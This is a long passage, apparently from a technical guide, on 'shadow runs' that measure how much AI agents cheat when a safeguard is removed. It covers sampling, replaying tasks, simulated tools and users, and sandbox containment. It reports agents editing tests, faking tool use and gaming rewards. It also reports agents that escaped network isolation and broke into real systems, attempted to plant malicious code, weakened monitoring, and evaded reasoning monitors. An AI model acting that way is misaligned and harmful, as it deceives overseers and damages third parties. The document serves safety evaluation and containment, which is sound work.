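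Williams and colleagues chose long sampling windows, hoping to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal patterns. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. To see how much the choice of traffic matters, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. Using the older conversations changed the rate by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. That was smaller than the largest errors from rebuilding the environment imperfectly, but it is still large for a safeguard decision, because it would turn an effect of 35 extra cheats per 1,000 tasks into 14 or 88.

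A shadow run should take its tasks from the last few weeks of work, unless the owner knows of a cycle that a short window would miss, such as month-end accounting. The tester should save the date of each task and the versions of the instructions and safeguards in force at the time. If the owner changed the safeguards during the window, the tasks from before the change belong to a different deployment.

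### What outside evaluators can do with public data

People outside a company rarely have access to its logs. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers drew 100,000 conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in real traffic after release.

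The estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. (A factor of 2 means the estimate was double or half the true rate.) The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside evaluator could use data like this to tell a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but the estimates would be much too imprecise to show that a rate had risen by a third.

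The predictions seem less accurate than these averages for the kinds of misbehavior closest to agents' work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, identifies six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. It puts the errors in those categories at about 37 times those in the others. But it also gives an average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include the same six, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation. A second measure, designed for rare events, also showed significantly worse predictions for the six. The gap in accuracy is probably real, but its size is unclear. A gap is unsurprising, since about 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer and 3% consisted of a greeting.

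Public logs of agents at work now exist. Baumann and colleagues' collection has grown to almost 18,000 sessions with 2 million tool calls. *AgentLogs* (2026) offers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories, nearly all from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. It criticises the smaller collection for covering only a few hundred repositories and for favouring successful work, because developers had to install a logging tool and commit its records.

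Williams and colleagues note that public tasks standing in for agentic work would need their own validation against private traffic. Until a company does this validation, an outside evaluator can remove a safeguard and report the effect on the public tasks, but has no measurement of how accurately that result predicts the effect in a private deployment.

### Oversampling risky tasks

If cheating is concentrated in a small part of a deployment, a plain random sample will contain few of the risky tasks. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future studies of rare failures. Researchers would divide the traffic into groups (strata), draw more tasks from the risky ones, and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

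In an invented deployment, 5% of tasks are high-risk and the agent cheats on 10% of them without the safeguard. On the other 95% it cheats on 0.4%. The tester draws 500 tasks from each group and expects 50 cheats in the first and 2 in the second. Dividing 52 cheats by 1,000 tasks gives 5.2%, which is badly wrong because high-risk work makes up half the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic. The correct calculation weights each group's rate by its share of the deployment:

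0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.4% = 0.88%

The same weights apply to τ. The tester calculates the difference between the arms within each group, then averages the differences, weighting each by its group's share of traffic.

Sampling equally from each group is a good way to learn about the risky group, but it does little to improve the estimate of the overall rate. The table shows the standard error, which is roughly how much chance typically moves the weighted estimate, for three ways of dividing 1,000 tasks.

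| High-risk tasks | Other tasks | Expected cheats | Standard error of the 0.88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 5 + 3.8 | 0.29 points |
| 500 | 500 | 50 + 2 | 0.28 points |
| 200 | 800 | 20 + 3.2 | 0.24 points |

If the sample is split equally between ordinary and high-risk tasks, the ordinary tasks still contribute almost half of the overall rate, and their estimated rate is based on about two cheats. One more cheat among them would raise the overall estimate from 0.88% to 1.07%. The best split includes about 200 high-risk tasks. It comes from Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes.

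Finding that division, called Neyman allocation, requires knowing the cheating rates in advance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, therefore consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, and sample each group in proportion to its size. Within a group, they favour cases that a risk score marks as likely errors and give those cases less weight in the estimate. They tested this on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents. On a breast-cancer dataset with 50 labelled cases, sampling by a poor risk score alone did slightly worse than plain random sampling, while combining the score with groups did better. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every task has some chance of being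 selected and the tester knows that chance.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, recommends the Hájek estimator when those chances are very unequal because it is more stable. This estimator divides the weighted number of failures by the sum of the weights.

A sample balanced for variety also needs weights. A random draw of 100 sessions from Lim and Neo's pool would have taken about 31 from a single repository. To cover more kinds of work, they took sessions from each repository in turn, up to four from each, and ended up with 41 repositories. This suits their comparison of models, but to estimate a rate for the whole pool, a tester would have to count four sessions at most from that one repository as 31% of the pool. One cheat among four would then add almost 8 percentage points to the estimate.

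### Tasks that cannot be replayed

Some tasks depend on things a sandbox can't safely or faithfully reproduce. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built test tasks from recorded coding sessions. They rejected sessions that were mainly for deployment operations or that depended on private credentials or the state of a live service. Only 109 of 11,260 sessions (0.97%) became tasks, but that share understates how much agent work can be replayed, because they also required mature public repositories, several user messages and results they could verify. Lu and colleagues likewise dropped work that needed outside credentials or unusual hardware.

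Choosing sessions that are easy to replay can narrow the sample further. *ShutdownMod* (2026) replays 50 recorded developer sessions to test how agents respond to shutdown. Each has a single task prompt and between 8 and 60 tool calls, and none contains images. Single-prompt tasks avoid a problem described by Kim and colleagues, where a user's recorded replies stop making sense once the agent takes a different path. But using only such tasks leaves out work in which users correct the agent as it goes. *ShutdownMod* describes its sample as representing replayable developer sessions rather than all agent activity.

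The safeguard may well have a different effect on the excluded tasks. An agent with production credentials has more ways to cheat than one that edits a small library. Ordinary logs can at least put a bound on the estimate's error, because they show how often the agent cheats on the excluded tasks with the safeguard on.

Suppose the tester can replay 70% of tasks and finds 35 extra cheats per 1,000 when the safeguard is off. On the other 30%, a complete log records 25 cheats per 1,000 with the safeguard on. Removing the safeguard there could at best eliminate those 25 and at worst lead to cheating on every task. The effect across the whole deployment is therefore between 17 and 317 extra cheats per 1,000, apart from sampling error. The lower limit is above zero, so the safeguard prevents some cheating. The upper limit is too high to be useful, and the tester needs an assumption about the excluded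 tasks to narrow the range. For example, if the effect on them were three times as large as on the replayed tasks, the overall effect would be 56 per 1,000. Without such an assumption, the tester should limit the claim to the tasks that could be replayed.

### Users who choose tasks because of the safeguard

Even a perfect sample contains only tasks that users assigned while knowing about the safeguard. A team may let an agent change its payment code only because a person approves every change. Without the approval step, the team might do that work by hand. The example below uses invented numbers.

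| Situation | Payment tasks | Other tasks | Total cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on | 100, with 2% cheating | 900, with 1% cheating | 11 |
| Approval off, same tasks | 100, with 20% cheating | 900, with 2% cheating | 38 |
| Approval off, team takes back 80 payment tasks | 20, with 20% cheating | 900, with 2% cheating | 22 |

A shadow run repeats the same tasks in both arms, so it finds 27 extra cheats. That is the right answer for a silent failure, because users who don't know the approval step has stopped working keep sending the same tasks. After an open removal, there would be only 11 extra cheats, but the team would also have lost the agent's help on 80 tasks, which τ doesn't count. A shadow run can also underestimate the extra cheats. If slow approvals had kept people from using the agent for urgent fixes, removing the step would bring in tasks that the sample never contained.

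The closest evidence is about new models. OpenAI warns that any release can change what users ask for, especially as they adapt to what the new model can do. Williams and colleagues found that changes in traffic between successive GPT-5 models caused fairly small errors, but they caution against assuming the errors would stay small after a sudden change in capability. Removing an approval step could change what users ask for just as abruptly. An owner who added the safeguard recently can compare the mix of tasks before and after, to estimate roughly which tasks users would start or stop giving the agent if the safeguard were removed.

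## Rebuilding the task so that the agent can repeat it

To repeat a task, the agent needs the files as they were, tools that respond as they would have, and sometimes a user who replies to it. The tester can rebuild these while the live task is running or weeks later, and can start the agent at the beginning of the task or partway through. These choices affect the cost of a run and what the comparison between the arms measures.

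### Mirroring a task or replaying it later

A tester who mirrors a task copies it as it arrives and starts the shadow runs at once. The shadow agent then finds the same package versions, open tickets and web pages as the live agent, and the tester can delete the copy when the runs end. A later replay depends on someone having saved the right version of the code, the developer's uncommitted files, the installed software and the tools' responses. Even with a good archive, the replay may differ from the original task if it relies on outside services, because a web page or database may have changed since.

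Replay puts less load on the computers than mirroring when live traffic is heaviest. Mirrored runs happen alongside the live ones, and with two arms, each mirrored task needs three agents running instead of one. Replays can run later, when traffic is low. They also let the tester repeat a task many times, choose tasks after learning which ones are risky, and rerun everything if the cheating detector turns out to have a bug. A reasonable compromise is to save a snapshot of a random sample of tasks as they arrive and run both arms within a day or two.

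Both arms should run in the same sandbox. Using the live task as the protected arm would save a run, but the arms would then differ in their environment as well as in the safeguard, and the environment alone can change how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which ChatGPT uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real traffic was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and suspect a mismatch, which they have since fixed, in the software that generated the replies. An error that large would hide the effect of most safeguards.

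Mirroring and replay can both leak the answer. The live agent may finish first and save its fix to a repository that the mirrored agent can read. By the time of a replay, the fix may be in the version history or in a newer release of the package, which is why Gui removed later commits from the test repositories. A leak gives the shadow agent a way to cheat that the live agent never had. To prevent this, the tester can give both arms a copy frozen when the live task began.

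### Starting at the beginning or at a decision point

A shadow run can start from the user's first message or from a decision point, a recorded moment at which the agent could either cheat or carry on honestly. Starting from a decision point takes far fewer tool calls. Suppose a typical task takes 200 calls, and in one task out of ten the tests are still failing at around call 150, when editing them becomes tempting. A tester who wants to see the agent face that situation 100 times would need about 1,000 runs from the beginning, or 200,000 calls. Runs started from 100 recorded moments of this kind would take about 50 calls each, or 5,000 in total.

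The late start answers a narrower question, though. If h stands for the history that leads to a decision point, and the agent makes one such decision per task, then

P(cheat) = Σ P(reach h) × P(cheat | h)

Removing a safeguard can change both how often the agent reaches a situation where it could cheat and how often it cheats once there. A late start reuses histories from protected runs, so it measures only the second change. In the example, 100 of 1,000 tasks reach the failing tests. If the agent then cheats in 25 of them with the safeguard on and 60 with it off, the late start gives a difference of 35 cheats per 1,000 tasks. But an agent that knows it can edit the tests may put less work into the code beforehand. If 120 tasks then reach the failing tests and the agent still cheats in 60% of them, it cheats in 72 tasks, and the true difference is 47. Running some tasks from the beginning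 both with and without the safeguard would show whether the agent reaches that situation more often without it.

Late starts also miss any cheating at moments that nobody marked as decision points. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by starting at random points. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more than one turn, but that may not hold for agents, whose early shortcuts can affect much of their later work.

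The agent produced the recorded prefix while the safeguard was on, so the prefix may contain signs of the safeguard. How to handle those signs depends on which kind of "off" the study is about.

| Sign in the prefix | For a silent failure | For an open removal |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction says the tests are read-only | Keep it | Delete it |
| The agent remarks that a reviewer will check its work | Keep it | Start before it |
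| An attempted edit fails with a permission error | Start before it | Start before it |

The failed edit is a problem in both cases, because the edit would have succeeded without a working lock. Deleting an instruction doesn't remove all its effects either. The agent may have planned its earlier work around the instruction, and a shadow run that starts late keeps that plan.

Another risk of editing the prefix is that the model may notice it did not write the history it is continuing. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, a digest on LessWrong, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models started from histories that already contained sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 Preview in none. The researchers warn that a model has little reason to continue a history it recognises as someone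 else's. This should matter less in a shadow run, where the same model usually wrote the prefix, but heavy editing or a model update since the original run could cause the same problem.

Resampling many times from one point can also show whether a single bad decision was a fluke. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that two OpenAI agents weakened the company's misalignment monitoring in October 2026, and that OpenAI now plans to resample how its agents continue from the same point. No results appear to be public yet.

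### Simulating the tools

Inside the sandbox, an agent can run many commands for real, such as editing a copied file or running a test suite, without affecting anyone. Other calls reach systems that the tester can't copy, such as a company's ticket tracker or a cloud service. Letting the agent act on the live versions could cause the harm that the study is trying to measure, so the tester can replace them with a tool simulator, a language model that writes the response a real tool would have given.

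Williams and colleagues tested this on their sample of about 120,000 Codex runs. They gave the simulator four aids.

1. **The original trajectory.** The simulator can see the recorded run. If the agent repeats a recorded call, it can get the recorded result, and a similar call gets a plausible variation. This also reproduces temporary outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
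2. **The code as it was.** A container (an isolated copy of the files and software) holds the repository at the right commit, including files that the developer had not committed. Commands that don't need the network or other outside state can run in it.
3. **A database of past tool responses.** The simulator can look up calls and responses from other conversations to learn what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
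4. **Read-only services.** The simulator can query network services to find out what a call would probably have returned, but can't change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the shared history followed by two versions of the agent's final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The realism win rate is how often the judge picked the simulated version, so 50% means it could do no better than guess. The rate was 11.6% with none of the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each tested aid appeared to help by itself, and the gains appeared to add up.

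GPT-5.4 produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5 repeated them. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools and was the model behind the judge. The researchers improved the prompts over eight rounds, alternating between making the simulator more convincing and making the judge more discerning. The near-even result is impressive because the judge could also have used differences in style between the two agents to tell the runs apart. But a judge and a simulator built on the same model may overlook the same flaws.

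Even a simulator with a high win rate could get rare events wrong, and so produce too much or too little misbehaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 repeat its own runs, and found that the simulated rates of misalignment were similar to those in real internal traffic, which is more relevant evidence for a shadow run than the win rate.

### When the new run leaves the recording

According to Williams and colleagues, the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. This is likely in the unprotected arm, where the model will leave the recording when it completes a cheat that the safeguard would have blocked, if not sooner. In the protected arm, the same model works under the same restrictions as before and will often stay close to the recording. The simulator will therefore tend to be less accurate in the unprotected arm, and its errors won't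 cancel out when the tester subtracts one arm's result from the other's.

A simulator that follows the recording can accidentally restore the safeguard in the unprotected arm. Suppose the live agent tried to edit a read-only test file and got a permission error. If the agent tries the same edit in the unprotected arm, the simulator will return the same error. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the agent edited the tests in 40 of them when it could. If the simulator wrongly rejected 10 of these edits and the agent then worked honestly in those tasks, the estimated effect would drop from 35 extra cheats to 25.

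The other aids have similar weaknesses. A database built while the safeguard was on contains many refused edits but no examples of what the tools return when such an edit succeeds. Read-only services block any cheat that requires a change on the service, such as an agent marking its own work as approved. The simulator has to generate a successful response and store it, so that the work still appears approved when the agent checks later.

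The tester can limit these errors by running as much as possible in the container, where the file system determines whether an edit succeeds. For the remaining calls, the tester should remove safeguard-caused responses from everything the simulator can access.

Measuring realism in the unprotected arm is harder, because there are no real unprotected runs for a judge to compare with the simulated ones. For tasks simple enough to run entirely in a container, the tester can repeat each task without the safeguard, once with the real tools and once with simulated ones. The judge can then compare the two sets of runs, and the tester can check whether the agent cheats equally often in both.

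### Simulating the user

Recorded user messages may no longer fit once the agent takes a different path, so the easiest solution is to end the shadow run when the agent hands the work back to the user. If cheating often comes later, for example after a user complains about failing tests, a language model has to play the user.

In *SWE-Together*, the simulated user works from the real user's goals and the circumstances in which they sent each later message. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either sends a message or stays silent, in which case the agent gets a neutral prompt to continue. Wu and colleagues asked four people to tell simulated users from real ones. The four mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%). The simulator repeated only about 71% to 74% of the original users' requests, depending on the coding agent.

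In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim and colleagues modelled what the user wanted, what they would accept and what led them to make each request. Their simulated user objects to an early commit only if the new agent commits early. To test the simulator, they replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. With a good simulator, the second agent should do better. With *SWE-WhatIf*, it won 66.3% of comparisons, based on how much of the work it completed and how many user messages it needed. With the *SWE-Together* simulator, it won 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance.

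Kim and colleagues also used a language model to label the simulators' mistakes. In 96.1% of replays, the *SWE-Together* simulator at least once let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in. *SWE-WhatIf* did so in only 5.6%, but in 52.2% it asked for something the real user never asked for, such as another run of the checks. Kim and colleagues were comparing a rival system with their own, so an independent check would be useful. Their result doesn't contradict the human judgments, because a message can sound like a real person and still come at the wrong moment.

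*SWE-WhatIf* reports that its simulated user ignores anything for which the recording holds no evidence. If read-only permissions stopped the live agent from editing tests, the recording shows no reaction to edited tests, so the simulated user will ignore them. A real developer might have noticed and had the agent undo the edit. More cheats could therefore survive to the end of the unprotected run than would with a real developer.

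Other limits of the simulated users could reduce cheating. The *SWE-WhatIf* user reads every tool call, while many developers only skim, and it asks for extra checks, which adds scrutiny that the deployment lacked. Both simulators also leave out things real users do. In *SWE-Together*, the user can't edit files or interrupt the agent, and *SWE-WhatIf* treats silence as acceptance. The tester should therefore record each cheat when it takes effect, before the simulated user replies, and report separately how many the agent later undid.

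### AISI's replay of an incident

During a hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI replayed the incident, using a late start, to find out what information would have made the model stop (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

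When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the model usually writes a summary and continues from that, a step known as compaction. Instead of replaying the full history, the researchers produced such a summary of everything up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. Editing one summary consistently is much easier than editing hundreds of tool calls, and agents on long tasks also continue from summaries in normal use.

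The original summary called real people "personas", so the researchers first replaced such wording with neutral terms. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of clarification, with up to 50 turns per run. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool responses, based on information in the original transcripts. A run counted as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the developer.

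Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Like a shadow run, this compares the model's behavior with and without an instruction, and the instruction cut continued attacks from 100% to 12%. With so few runs, the true rate under the prohibition could be about 3% to 31%. The researchers also put the prohibition in the summary, while an owner would normally put it in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might have a different effect.

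The researchers also asked the models about the attack without resuming the task. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise's scope. When it resumed the task from the same kind of summary, it attacked anyway. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said it would harm real people. For three of the five, the gap between their answers and their actions was small or absent when the question was whether the developer was real. A tester therefore can't replace a shadow run by asking an agent whether it would cheat.

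#### A follow-up with 100 scenarios

The replay covers a single incident, which AISI chose because the model had attacked. To see whether the behaviour was more common, the researchers created 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models. Each run started from a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. The table shows how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

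| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never got this far, yet all three frequently continued the attack in the replay. Part of the gap arises because the replay also counted preparation, and part may come from the different scenarios. But the replay also put the models in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had already begun, while in the follow-up they would have had to start one themselves. Treating the replay's results as the rate for a typical exercise would greatly overestimate how often these models attack.

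The two zeros in the table also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasons were mostly practical barriers, such as steps that failed or that it expected to fail. The simulator determines whether many of those steps work, so GPT-5.5 might have attacked in a more permissive simulation. A shadow run can underestimate cheating in the same way if its simulator makes cheating harder than it would really be.

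Limits on run length can also hide attacks. Opus 4.8 reasoned so long that 153 of its 200 runs reached the maximum context length before the turn limit, and the researchers think its attack rate could be higher in longer runs. In a shadow run, the tester should record how many runs in each arm reach the context limit. If unprotected runs tend to be longer, a shared limit will cut off more of them and shrink the measured difference.

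Some of the models treated a routine message telling them to continue as permission to attack, so a simulated user that mostly tells the agent to carry on could unintentionally seem to give that permission. GPT-6 Astra's result is particularly hard to interpret because the model usually said its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their main replay analysis because of similar doubts.

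Järviniemi and colleagues tested every model with the cyber classifiers switched off. These are filters meant to catch misuse of a model for hacking. The study therefore does not measure how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped. To measure that, AISI would have to repeat the runs from the same summaries with the classifiers on.

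## Keeping an unprotected run from causing harm

A shadow run lets an agent do things that its owner normally prevents, so the tester has to contain it so that none of its actions reach real people or systems. This containment stays on in every arm and has to withstand the worst the agent might do without the safeguard.

Containment and the safeguard under study are easy to separate in the read-only tests example.

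| Part of the setup | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions on the copied test files | Read-only | Writable |
| Repository the agent works in | Disposable copy | Disposable copy |
| Connection to the company's real repository | None | None |
| Passwords and access tokens | Dummies | Dummies |
| Record of the agent's actions | Outside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |

Only the first row changes between the arms. If the agent edits a test, the edit disappears when the tester deletes the copy. The deployment's other safeguards, such as a filter against misuse, also stay on unless the study is about them. In an arm with no safeguards, containment is the only protection.

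Containment can also hide cheating, because a contained agent can't take shortcuts that require access to a live system. The tester should list the shortcuts that containment blocks and report that the estimate excludes them.

### When one mechanism serves both purposes

A network block can stop a coding agent from downloading a published fix, but it also keeps the agent from contacting anyone outside, so a tester can't safely remove it to measure how much cheating it prevents. The tester can instead keep the block in place in both arms and run a local server inside it to answer the agent's requests. In the protected arm, the server returns the refusal that the agent would see in deployment. In the unprotected arm, it returns copies of web pages and packages as they were when the live task began. If a fix was already public by then, the copies should include it, because the live agent could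 have found it without the block.

When the agent tries to send something, the server stores it and returns a plausible reply. This setup will miss some cheating because no archive holds every page an agent might request. Counting the requests for missing pages gives a rough idea of how much cheating is missed.

An approval step may also control the release of code to customers. In that case, automatic approval in the unprotected arm should change only the copied repository. If a blocking monitor also protects outside systems, a second monitor must be protecting them before the tester switches off the first.

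### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in hacking exercises had acted against real targets. None of these exercises was a shadow run, but in each the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and relied on the test environment to prevent harm.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, and OpenAI names this cheating as a main cause of the incident. Many had found the correct answer days earlier but kept going because they thought the grader also checked how they had found it. It didn't, so the later attacks could not have raised their scores.

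Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a pilot of a few hundred runs could easily have included no such run.

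AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The most serious action, which AISI later replayed, was the attempt to insert malicious code into a stranger's software. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

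| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections off | Production system prompts and agent software, automatic review of actions, safety classifiers, monitoring of the models' reasoning | Classifiers and monitoring against misuse | Classifiers against hacking |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Time before the testers noticed | About 8 days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | About 3 months for the earliest incidents | Up to 3 days |

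The models in Anthropic's incidents still had their safety training, but it did not reliably stop them. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded again that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of models. The incidents still show that containment can't depend on the agent noticing that it has reached a real system.

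After its incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software. This comparison resembles a shadow run on test tasks, with both protections removed together. OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves, and its phrase "can drop" suggests that the figure is the largest reduction it saw. Even so, good behaviour with the protections in place is poor evidence that the model will be safe without them.

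These were all hacking exercises, in which the agents were told to attack something. Ordinary coding tasks include no such instruction, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday work. The causes OpenAI identifies are less specific to hacking. During training, one of its agents was supposed to recreate a software package, but it obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

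Impossible tasks seem to increase the risk of harm. OpenAI's exercise included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. AISI found that a faulty prompt had sometimes led its agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the task's scope, although agents also did so in some runs with the correct instructions. A tester can accidentally create the same problem in a shadow run by removing a password or service that the task needs. The agent then can't complete the task honestly and may start looking for ways to go beyond the task's scope.

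### What the organisations changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluations and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It is moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls meant to keep one compromised workload from opening a path to the internet. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

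Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has committed to wider continuous monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on the companies that supply its test environments. In a separate post on outside testers, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees with them on internet access, isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions.

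AISI ended all the affected runs within an hour of its security alert and paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It promised to control internet access more tightly, use monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and review how it designs evaluations, including whether agents can solve the tasks as intended. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

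### Requirements for a shadow run

The sandbox needs to have no route to live systems, including the company's internal ones. Telling the agent in the prompt that the network is off isn't enough, as Anthropic's incidents show. The tester should also isolate the runs from each other and rebuild the environment after each one. In both OpenAI's and AISI's exercises, agents that should have been working separately shared information. Such sharing is dangerous, and it would also ruin a shadow run's statistics, because one agent's cheat could spread to the next run.

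The sandbox should not contain real credentials. If the task needs a password, the tester can supply a dummy that only the simulated service accepts. A tool simulator should replace any service that can change something, such as a payment system. Even a read-only query to a live service can send private text to whoever runs the service. Using saved responses instead avoids this. If the simulator must query a live service, it should send only requests that the tester has approved in advance.

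Someone also has to watch the runs as they happen. The containment monitor should be separate from both the safeguard under study and the cheating detector, and the agent should be unable to change it. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors for this kind of behaviour during the investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a later Anthropic analysis, which found that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor should therefore check network traffic and commands as well as the model's reasoning.

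A written stop rule should list the events that end a run and name the person who receives every warning. At OpenAI, a team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that access was. For a shadow run, the rule might cover any contact with an outside address, a message to a real person, contact between runs, or an attempt to alter the monitor. Editing a copied test should not trigger the rule, because the study measures that behaviour. Nobody is waiting for a shadow run's output, so the system can pause the run automatically and a person can investigate afterwards. If the fault could affect other runs, both arms should pause.

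Stopped runs belong in the results. In the earlier example, the agent completed a cheat in 60 of 1,000 unprotected tasks and 25 of 1,000 protected ones. If the tester had stopped 10 other unprotected runs before they finished, removing the safeguards would add between 35 and 45 cheats per 1,000 tasks, depending on how many of those 10 runs would have ended in cheating.

Before the first run, someone other than the person who built the sandbox should test it from the inside. They can try to reach a harmless outside address, search for working credentials, trigger a false alarm and confirm that the run stops. They should test each arm, since the settings differ, and retest after every change. They should also confirm that the task has an honest solution.

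Environments from outside suppliers need the same check. Anthropic and OpenAI had both used the testing company Irregular, whose *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. This risk is greater in shadow runs because their recorded tasks often name the company's real servers and customers.

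### Privacy of replayed data

Real tasks contain real people's data, and a developer who agrees to a replay can't consent for the customers whose records are in the files. For its ChatGPT simulation, OpenAI used data only from users who allow such use, automatically removed account details and other identifying information before running the evaluations, and published only aggregate results. A company testing its own agent also needs to check whether its customer contracts permit this use of data.

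Removing identifiers from a coding task can break it. If a test expects the customer name "Rossi" and the tester replaces the name only in the data file, the test fails through no fault of the agent. The tester has to make the same replacement everywhere and should rerun the original tests afterwards.

The tester should scan configuration files, old versions of the code, recorded command output and stored tool responses for passwords and access keys, and replace each one with a dummy in the same format. If the scan finds a key that still works, the owner should cancel it and issue a new one.

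The tester also has to decide how long to keep the data. Deleting everything quickly protects privacy, but the tester then can't fix a faulty detector or investigate a problem discovered later. Anthropic could find incidents from April only because it still had the transcripts in July. One workable rule is to keep the copied tasks and transcripts until reviewers have checked the results, then delete them by a date set in advance and retain only the outcome counts. The tester can make an exception for runs under investigation. If a user withdraws permission earlier, the tester should remove the task from both arms.

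Few reviewers need to see the full material. In the investigation of AISI's incident, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted versions, as Järviniemi and colleagues describe. The same limits should apply to judge models, because sending a transcript to another company's model discloses it to that company.

### When to weaken the safeguard only partly, or not run

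Partial weakening makes sense when containment can handle only some of the actions that the safeguard blocks. Suppose an approval step covers both code changes and commands to a cloud service that the tester can't simulate. The tester can remove the approval requirement for code changes and leave the cloud commands blocked, but the result then applies only to code changes.

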